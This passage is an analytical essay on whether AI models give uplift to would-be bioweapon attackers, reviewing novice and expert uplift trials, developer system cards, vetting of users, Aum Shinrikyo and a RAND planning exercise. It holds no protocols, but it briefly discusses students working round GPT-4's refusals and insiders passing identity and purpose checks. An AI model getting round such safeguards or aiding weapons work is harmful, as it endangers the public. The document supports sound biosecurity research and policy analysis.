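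Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two. Their team, from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, where participants chose pieces from a supplied set and a method of joining them. A model with enough context should have been able to help with this.

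According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of those requested the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. Many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones, so the other 44 had not all started with the right materials and failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong joining method. The remaining 29 reached the bench step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 56 had started with a workable plan, the success rate would have been 21%.

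This is good evidence that hands-on skill was not the only bottleneck, but it doesn't show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway, which is why they say the success rate could be "as high as" 41%. The 29 people who found the right plan were probably also more careful or more able than the rest, and 17 of them still failed.

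Under the generous assumption that all 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan and did as well at the bench as the 29, about 25 of them would have completed the task, and the AI group's success rate would have risen from 16% to 32%. That would be a large improvement on the internet group's 18%, but these people would still have needed to produce the virus, which only 18% of the AI group managed.

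Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers infer that future trials could find more uplift. That seems likely, though better advice is only part of what a novice needs, and the 2025 trial gives reason not to predict laboratory results from the quality of a model's answers. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

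The reanalysis bears on what the Hindustan Times, drawing on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, calls the paradox of uplift, which is that someone who needs a model's help can't tell when the help is bad. Many of the participants illustrated her point by taking unworkable plans to the bench. But the paradox matters less as models make fewer errors, so it may not describe models later than those of 2025. Ouagrham-Gormley also has other reasons for thinking biological weapons are hard to make, and better advice would not answer those so easily.

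### Novices at a computer

The effect of a model looks very different when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

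The use of newer models can't explain the contrast with Active Site's results, because the two studies used several of the same models. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. They recommend measuring separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. The size of the gap between these two studies therefore means little, but its direction suggests that a model that helps people answer questions won't necessarily help them finish a job. A written test supplies the question and the relevant facts, while the people in Active Site's laboratory first had to work out what to ask.

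Even on computer-based tasks, the novices got less from the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, the Hindustan Times reports, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between the assisted novices and the models alone reflects the use of newer models. Although the assisted novices outscored the experts on average, they still got most of the answers wrong.

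The comparison with experts also favours the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say their novices had ample time. Six of the eight problem sets went to only ten people without a scientific background, who each answered many questions. The other two sets, which required programming, went to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an average malicious person would lack. These factors are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference, but they weaken the claim that novices can now outperform experts.

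A much smaller trial asked novices for a whole written plan instead of answers to separate questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people with no scientific training and at most an undergraduate education spent five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans on 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

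Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives a novice material uplift. The design supports that conclusion only indirectly, because no group worked with the internet alone. Comparing two models mainly helps a developer decide whether a release adds to the danger from models people can already download. The zeros do limit how much uplift most participants can have received, since nobody could have scored lower without AI.

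Reflection also reports that Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly on a test about human pathogens, where a score of 31% is above the median expert's. Yet nine out of ten novices using Beam produced a worthless plan. This may be partly because Beam refuses dangerous requests more often than most comparable models, in which case its low score reflects its safeguards as well as the novices' limitations.

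The person who scored 56 matters more to Amodei's argument than the 17 who scored zero, because Amodei is worried only about the malicious person who succeeds. But one high score among ten people is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, so a trial of this size can't establish how common such people are. Active Site's trial, with 77 people using AI, allows a somewhat better estimate, though even there the main result depended on nine individuals.

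### Which skills take weeks and which take years

The most direct dispute about the novice is between Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio in October 2026, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the foundational laboratory skills that people learn in weeks or months, not the expert judgement that takes years. They include recognising common failures, such as contamination, among these foundational skills because the remedies are well documented.

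As evidence that ordinary people can learn such skills, they cite the 131,500 biological and biomedical science degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022. They also cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the iGEM competition in engineering biology each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. But most of these people had teachers or at least teammates, and a lone attacker would have neither.

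Active Site's trial is a better test, because its participants had no teacher. More than half of those with only the internet learned to keep cells alive and growing within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult, since people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye from a mentor. Jia and colleagues seem to be right about this skill. Participants did much worse on the other core tasks, and over 90% of them failed to complete all three. So a novice may well learn a single technique in weeks, but most need more than two months to learn several and get them all to work.

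In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of techniques. She includes how an organisation arranges its work as well as what individuals and teams know, and she concludes that no single person can possess all of it. She adds that written procedures are never universal, because water, equipment, materials and local expertise differ between laboratories. Someone has to adapt the procedure, and a model's instructions don't supply the experience needed to do so.

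Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent samples and extensive instructions to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make the process work. The designers had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years, bringing the total to five. This is strong evidence that instructions are not enough, especially since the staff at Stepnogorsk were not novices. But they were trying to produce a state's weapon at a new plant, and a lone attacker would attempt something far smaller, so the example is weaker evidence that a novice would fail than that a new state programme would.

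Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that current assessments stop at the laboratory stage, when a biological agent still has to go through processing, larger-scale production, testing and dissemination, each requiring its own skills, before it becomes a weapon. An attacker who needs a large quantity of an agent would face most of these stages. Righetti's threat model is an epidemic, in which the agent spreads partly by contagion, so bulk production matters less. Jia and colleagues' "simplest path" is hard for outsiders to assess because anyone who spelled it out would be publishing a guide.

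The two sides still disagree most about how far a novice can get without adapting a procedure to his own circumstances. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to do this takes months to years, so if the attacker can't avoid it, their timetable of weeks is too short. Active Site's trial hardly tested the point, because its participants worked in a professional laboratory already stocked with suitable equipment and materials. Someone starting from nothing at home would have to choose and set up all of this himself. Better models might guide him through that, and Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that robotics and automated laboratories could one day reduce the competence he needs. Until someone tests novices who start from nothing, the trial gives only limited support to either side.

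### How much protection rare intent gives

Even if the alarmed side is right about ability, Manheim's point still stands. He thinks people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of CSET concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them in an attack.

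This is strong evidence about people with PhDs but weaker evidence against Amodei, who fears that people who already have the motive will acquire the skill. His argument concerns people who want to kill indiscriminately and are now limited to simpler weapons. Transformer gives the example of the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he could. The record of biological attacks can't show whether he would, because hardly anyone like him has ever had the choice.

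The fact that hardly anyone wants to carry out an attack can be enough protection while few people are able to, but it also protects less as more people become capable. At the rate Righetti assumes, the 52,000 science and engineering graduates who are capable today would make about one attempt every 640 years. If a model made all 20 million graduates who could afford the equipment equally capable, the same rate would produce more than one attempt every two years. No trial has found an effect anywhere near that large, and the rate is a guess.

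The rarity of intent doesn't show that uplift is small, because halving the number of people who want to attack leaves relative uplift unchanged. Someone persuaded by Manheim that few people want to attack can consistently believe that models help novices a great deal and that the total danger from novices is low.

A lone attacker also has to stay motivated. Active Site paid its participants by the hour and offered a bonus for completing the study, yet 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A lone attacker would have no pay and no supervisor, though he might be more determined than any paid volunteer. A model that made the work faster or less discouraging could help more attackers persist, even if it did little to improve the skill of those who would have persisted anyway.

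## The skilled individual and the insider

A trained biologist starts with much of what the lone novice lacks. He can do most of the laboratory work and has a fair chance of noticing when a model gives him bad advice. An insider is someone with authorised access, whether skilled or not, though analysts often treat any trained biologist as one. Expertise and access tend to go together because institutions mostly admit people with training, but they remove different obstacles, and a language model can pass on only expertise.

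### Expertise and access

Separating the two gives four kinds of lone attacker.

| | Authorised access | No authorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | A scientist at a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens | A biologist working at home |
| Untrained | A building manager with keys to that laboratory | The lone novice |

The biologist at home has the skill but must obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention. The building manager has access but lacks knowledge. If that were all he lacked, a model might help him more than anyone else in the table, because absolute uplift tends to be largest for attackers who are already good at every other step. But he would usually lack hands-on skill too, and most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not acquire enough of it in eight weeks.

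Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was a trained scientist with authorised access who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died in 2008, before any trial. Righetti counts him as a lone wolf because nobody gave him orders. The same category includes Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Omar Mateen, who was inspired by jihadist ideology but not directed by ISIS. Aum Shinrikyo falls outside Righetti's definition because more than five of its members worked on weapons of mass destruction.

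The definition is consistent, but it is a poor guide to who would benefit from AI. If the investigators were right about Ivins, he already had the knowledge and equipment he needed, so a model that taught laboratory skills would not have helped him. A lack of intent or a fear of being caught more likely held him back before 2001. An untrained man with the same intent would have faced nearly all the obstacles that Ivins's knowledge and equipment spared him.

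Righetti does use degrees to separate trained from untrained people when he calculates the risk. He says he could have sorted them by wealth instead, or by how readily they act on their goals. Sorting them by access would have been harder, because his model counts people who could make a virus themselves. His wider list of threats treats theft from a laboratory as a separate way of acquiring a pathogen, and an insider who steals one skips the laboratory work that much of the calculation depends on. Although Ivins is an example of the attacker in Righetti's threat model, the anthrax letters are not an example of the attack, because they fall outside his definition of an epidemic.

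### What a specialist still lacks

AI arguably adds little to a skilled attacker, because he already knows how to do the work and could have worked out or looked up most of what a model provides. Chan and colleagues expect experts in the relevant field to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but little new basic competence.

This is persuasive as long as the whole attack lies within one field, but many attacks would not. A virologist may know little about engineering or computing, and in those subjects he is a novice who knows how to study. In ordinary research he would ask a colleague, but an attacker who did that would risk being reported. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts can use AI as a bridge into neighbouring disciplines. If so, a model could replace an accomplice as well as a teacher.

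Suppose a project has two parts, and a specialist has an 80% chance of completing the part in his own field and a 5% chance of completing the other. His chance of completing both is 4%. A model that raised his chance in his own field to 90% would increase this to only 4.5%, while one that raised his chance on the other part to 30% would increase it to 24%. A test of virologists on virology would miss nearly all of the larger gain.

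Training may also help someone use a model better. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists also don't know everything in their own fields, as virologists' low scores on the troubleshooting test showed. But the test was written, and a virologist who fails a question might still solve the problem in a laboratory by trial and error.

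### GPT-4 with biologists and students

The first sizeable comparison of trained and less trained users is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists, all with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages of a biological attack, from first idea to release. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

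The biologists gained more than the students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, compared with 0.25 and 0.41 for the students. At face value, this contradicts the idea that experts have the least to gain.

However, the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, partly because few of them used language models often enough to know how to coax answers out of one. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its refusals. By one rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The biologists' larger gain might therefore reflect their training, a model that refused less often, or both. The students were also older and better educated than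 OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, although OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only test. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time for either group, which counts against the view that the benefit to experts is speed. But each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, which left little time to save, and the model could not browse the web or analyse data. A specialist might still save weeks on a year-long project.

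On two of the five stages, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of biologists without it. This is some evidence that a model can substitute for training when the task is to write a plan. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and they concluded that, rather than planning, the bottlenecks were more likely to be laboratory access and relevant expertise, both of which a skilled insider has.

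### Expert trials in 2026

More recent evidence on trained users comes mostly from system cards, the reports AI developers publish on the testing of new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, with a moderately resourced, expert-backed team as an example of an attacker. A lone specialist who wants a known weapon fits neither description, although a model that could guide a graduate through the work could presumably help a specialist too.

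Anthropic says that crossing CB-2 should mean a major change in what attackers can do, like gaining "continuous access to a world-leading expert". This is close to the missing colleague, and the company tested the model for it in three ways. It asked specialists to compare the model with human experts and other sources of varying quality. It also ran an uplift trial in which biology PhD graduates constructed catastrophic scenarios and assessors judged their feasibility. Finally, it compared the model with top performers in the US labour market at predicting what biological sequences do and designing improved ones, and the model nearly matched the leading experts.

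Every plan produced by the graduates, or by the model working alone, had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. The specialists who tested the model praised its ability to bring together published work from several fields, but found that it made plans too complicated and was poor at distinguishing feasible ideas from infeasible ones. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have offered some help in working across disciplines, and nearly an expert's skill at sequence design, but not the judgement of an expert in the unfamiliar field.

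Anthropic concludes that the model is a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". The contrast between the graduates and the experts is good evidence that expertise still mattered, but weaker evidence that the model multiplied it. A better test would compare experts using the model with equally good experts working without it. The specialists' opinions offer some support for the multiplier claim. According to an online digest of the card, also called *Claude Mythos Preview*, their median rating of the model's uplift was 2 out of 4, and none gave the top rating.

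In another trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for a virus that is difficult to make but already described in the literature. The digest reports that those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The digest's chapter on these tests, *Section 2*, reports that the comparison group had the lowest average score and Mythos Preview working without a human had the highest. The model therefore appears to have helped trained people with this written task, though their involvement may have lowered its score.

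Whether a model gives a skilled attacker uplift depends largely on whether saving time counts. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview may save even experts substantial time. It concedes that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, this and many other models already give "significant help" to expert teams by making them more productive. It reserves the threshold for a larger change, and leaves open how much the model might speed up the work of attackers who already have the expertise. Someone worried about a specialist with limited time and privacy could reasonably give speed more weight than it gets under this threshold.

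Anthropic became less confident over the following months. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, again with some uncertainty, and described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this verdict rests mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful help. These tests also depend on the testers' judgement, and a tester who draws out less than the model can do will make it look safer than it is.

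### When the attacker passes the checks

Developers increasingly protect capable models by checking who the users are and what they want. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted individuals and organisations. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises to expand access for "qualified defenders". OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, for trusted developers of tools against future outbreaks.

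Checks like these make sense against a lone novice, who has no laboratory to vouch for him, but they work much less well against an insider. Ivins's job was to develop anthrax vaccines, and a scientist with that job is a qualified defender by any ordinary standard. Such a person can pass an identity check without forging anything.

A check on the user's purpose could in principle still catch him, but his harmful questions may look much like his everyday ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that beneficial and harmful uses are often hard to tell apart. It also says that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which is why legitimate researchers want fuller access to it. Chan and colleagues conclude that model-level safeguards are less effective because insiders can get round such checks.

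The risk of approving an insider depends on what the model can add to his skills. If it only makes him a little faster, approving him adds little risk, and the locks and inventories at his laboratory matter far more. If it can do the work of a colleague from another field, access may give him the one thing he lacked. Vetting still keeps most people out and leaves a record of who had access. But it can't detect a change of intent after someone is approved, so the developer also has to monitor how approved people use the model.

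### Why the laboratory evidence is thin

The evidence on trained users described so far comes from written work. A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, was supposed to go further. The laboratory's partner, OpenAI (2024), promised to assess "both experts and novices" as they carried out physical tasks. In its own announcement, Los Alamos also spoke of testing experts, although Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first experiment would involve someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology.

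In the end, the published pilot included no experts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports results for ten Los Alamos employees with no experience in laboratory biology, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) calls them "nonexperts". The study is therefore not evidence about scientists at a weapons laboratory, even though its participants worked at one.

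The participants tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the other group completed all the steps. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. A difference of one person is far too small to establish uplift, and staff had helped people who got stuck.

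Two other projects come closer to skilled laboratory work, but neither measures how much AI helps a skilled person. Chan and colleagues found that junior researchers could carry out successful gene-editing experiments with an AI system called CRISPR-GPT, but they report no comparison with similar researchers working without it. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a standard procedure over several rounds of experiments. This is evidence about the quality of the model's ideas, but it doesn't show how much a trained person would gain from using them.

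Human trials of any kind are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as of July 2025. It evidently left out OpenAI's older study of GPT-4. Anthropic's trial was again a written one, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

Practical difficulty is part of the explanation. The Los Alamos researchers say a laboratory trial can take months to plan and run, which makes it impractical to repeat for every new model. They also recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone in the control group can finish, since otherwise a model has little room to help. Their own task was too easy even for beginners. A trial with specialists would need a much harder task, which would take longer and might have to resemble dangerous work more closely.

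Security adds to the difficulty. OpenAI kept its study to 100 people partly because every repetition would expose a new group to information about biological threats. It used a different biological agent for each task, so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Participants had to be American citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. Staff watched the biologists in person and took away their phones. The study was a written exercise of at most five hours, and a laboratory trial lasting months would need more precautions.

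Even a well-funded trial of specialists would reveal more about the skilled individual than about the insider. The organisers would give every participant the same authorised access to a lab bench and materials, so comparing the trial's two groups could not show how much that access helps an attacker.

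## Terrorist groups

A terrorist group can recruit people with a wider range of skills than any single member has, and it can pay for a building, equipment and people's time. But it also has problems that a lone attacker avoids. Members have to divide the work and trust one another, and each extra person who knows about the project might talk. The group also has to obtain materials without attracting attention, and its leaders have to prefer a biological weapon to one that is easier to use.

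Organisational capacity is one of the six attributes in Zhang's scheme. His lowest tier is a group of up to four people who do everything themselves, and his highest is an institution of a hundred or more that can run several projects at once and keep its knowledge when members leave. He cites research linking a group's size and connectedness to how many people it kills. But most terrorism involves conventional weapons, and the largest group known to have attempted a biological attack harmed nobody with it.

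### Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek says the group had the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. He draws on interviews that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted with senior members, some of them on death row. Danzig and colleagues published the second edition of their study, *Aum Shinrikyo*, in 2012.

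By 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before doing doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

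The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to mass killing after a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections. The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin and produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no ill effects, and a member who reportedly fell into a tank and nearly drowned did not get sick either. The cult still sprayed the liquid from trucks near places including two American naval bases, an airport and the parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

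Later that year police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. It did not start again until 1992, so secrecy had delayed its work by well over a year. This time it used anthrax, and again it harmed nobody, most likely because it had only a harmless vaccine strain. Fear of being traced also kept the cult away from legitimate suppliers, which may be one reason it never obtained a dangerous strain. Yet the police were far from vigilant. When neighbours complained about a foul smell in 1993, officers took samples but did not test them until after the sarin attack of 1995.

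Bleek considers the failure "over determined". If the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude equipment would have made few other people ill. If the cult had had a one-in-ten chance of completing each of four steps, its overall chance would have been one in 10,000. A model that made one step certain would have raised this only to one in 1,000. The model would have had to make three steps certain to give the cult a 10% chance.

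### Technical error or bad organisation

Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding of Endo's. This fits a common view that Aum failed because it got the science wrong. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) likewise blames a poor understanding of the bacterium, and reports a concern that AI could close such gaps. Sandbrink concedes that Aum also had other reasons for failing. He adds that a model might have helped al-Qaeda's lead scientist, Rauf Ahmed, who specialized in food production, learn about biological weapons.

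*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws the most alarming lesson from Aum Shinrikyo, that similar groups with AI could achieve "far more devastating results". Its example is the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. But success with a chemical weapon is weak evidence that a group could make a biological one. Richard Danzig said at the launch of the first edition of his study of the cult that a trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's Seiichi Endo lacked that feel because he was a specialist working outside his field, trained on viruses rather than bacteria. A model could have given him facts about bacteria more easily than hands-on skill.

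Other scholars put more weight on how the cult ran itself, which better scientific advice would not have fixed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership for the failures in those two programmes. The cult's wider interests support this view. Members dreamed of plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine, and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. The biologists worked for paranoid leaders who sometimes diverted them to other projects, and they ate badly, slept little and regularly took LSD.

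Neither reading fully explains the failure. The same leader ran the chemical programme with much the same disorder, yet it produced sarin that killed people on several occasions, so bad management can't be the whole reason the biological work failed. But the cult also had evidence from the mice that its liquid did not work, and sprayed it anyway. A model might have explained why the mice survived, but leaders who ignored the test might have ignored the explanation too.

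Bleek gives about equal weight to Aum's bungling and to the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group may be less inept. That warning seems to apply to AI, because technical advice helps most when a group tests its work and acts on the results, which Aum did not do. An expert worried about AI and terrorism should therefore consider a better-run group with similar funds, and then ask how likely such a group is to exist.

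### Weapons work as a collective achievement

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail, because success also depends on how it organises the work, how its managers behave and whether the social environment lets people learn from one another. She finds that these factors held back both Aum and much larger state programmes. They matter more in covert programmes, because secrecy restricts who can share knowledge with whom.

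*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, describes factors that affect a programme's results, including whether managers rule by trust or tyranny, whether specialists from different fields can understand one another, and, outside the programme, how much priority political leaders give it. Knowledge tends to move with people, so a protocol usually reaches a new laboratory with a researcher who can demonstrate it. Research on ordinary firms suggests that the knowledge hardest to move lies in working relationships. A group that recruits one good scientist therefore gains less capability than that scientist's old laboratory had.

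A model could plausibly supply some of what such a group lacks. It could advise on a discipline that nobody in the group knows, help a chemist and a biologist understand each other, and suggest the adjustments that a written procedure leaves out. It could also keep the project's records in order, so that the group would lose less knowledge if a member were arrested or defected.

AI might also let a terrorist group be smaller. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of giving the project away in a given year. A group of 15 then has a 46% chance of keeping the secret for the year, while a group of five has a 77% chance. A model that replaced ten advisers would make the plot much more likely to stay secret, even if it didn't improve anyone's laboratory skills. An uplift trial that measured only laboratory success would miss this benefit.

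But a model can't make a leader accept bad news, make frightened subordinates admit mistakes, or give a team practice at working together. Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, points out that AI's usefulness also depends on a group's "absorptive capacity", its ability to take in and use outside knowledge. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. This is a fair warning about specialised design tools. It is less convincing about a general assistant that can help users with the problems it creates, although they still have to notice them.

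### Why groups prefer guns and explosives

Aum was unusual in wanting a biological weapon. Out of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, Mouton and colleagues count 36 that used one, or about one in 5,800. (They print the share as 0.0001%, but their figures give 0.017%.) The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero.

Conventional weapons have worked better for terrorists than chemical and biological ones. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Peter Bergen notes that the anthrax letters killed five people, while Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in a nightclub. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a CIA officer who worked against the network told Bergen that the blast, not the gas, was killing the victims. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population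 larger than New York City's, yet the mustard gas it made was weak.

A lack of education doesn't explain this record. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of those who attended had scientific or technical degrees.

How much an AI model could change a group's preference depends on what the group wants from a weapon. Suppose a shooting has a 90% chance of killing ten people, and a biological attack has a 1% chance of killing 500. The expected death tolls are nine and five. If a model raised the biological attack's chance of success to 5%, its expected toll would rise to 25, and a group that cared only about expected deaths would switch. A group that needed an attack that was likely to succeed would still choose the shooting, because the biological attack would fail 95% of the time.

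Most groups seem to be of the second kind. Bergen cites other terrorism scholars who find that terrorists typically favour accessible, reliable technologies. Aum was closer to the first kind, since it kept trying biological weapons despite three years of failure. But even Aum ended up relying on sarin, and Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

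Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that those warnings have long rested on the false assumption that biological weapons are cheap and easy to make. They accept that many pathogens and most of the equipment have legitimate uses and are not hard to acquire. But living organisms are less predictable than nuclear materials because they evolve and respond to small differences in handling, so developers face a long process of trial and error at every stage. Lentzos and colleagues conclude that skill in handling pathogens is a greater barrier than obtaining them. They also criticize planning exercises for tending to feature the worst case, such as smallpox or an engineered virus, when violent groups have in practice used much simpler methods, as when a cult put salmonella in salad bars.

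The article predates today's models, and its comparison of AI to an "extremely junior analyst" comes from a 2023 British assessment. Its argument about living organisms has held up better. A model can shorten trial and error by suggesting what to try next, but the group still needs time, space and people to run the trials.

Lentzos and colleagues also argue that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple. This argument has some force for states but less for groups, because hardly any groups have tried. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon. One was Aum's, and the other was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed people. Two cases are too few to tell how much the rarity of such attacks is due to the difficulty of the work and how much to lack of interest.

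Despite the history he recounts, Bergen is alarmed, and thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. His evidence includes a test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 models gave information about weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available. That result is a reason to expect groups to know more, but it gives little reason to expect them to abandon guns or to run a long secret project better than Aum did.

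### RAND's 2024 planning exercise

The best-known experiment with teams, by Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, is now dated because it tested language models from the summer of 2023. In an earlier exercise, three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. That exercise found potential for uplift, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that it had no control group, which the RAND experiment included.

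RAND formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four roles: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. For each role, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

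Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They explained their highest and lowest scores at a two-day meeting before settling on final scores. The overall "viability" score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, so a plan with 9 for one and 1 for the other would score 3 rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. This makes sense because an attack has to work both biologically and operationally.

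| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

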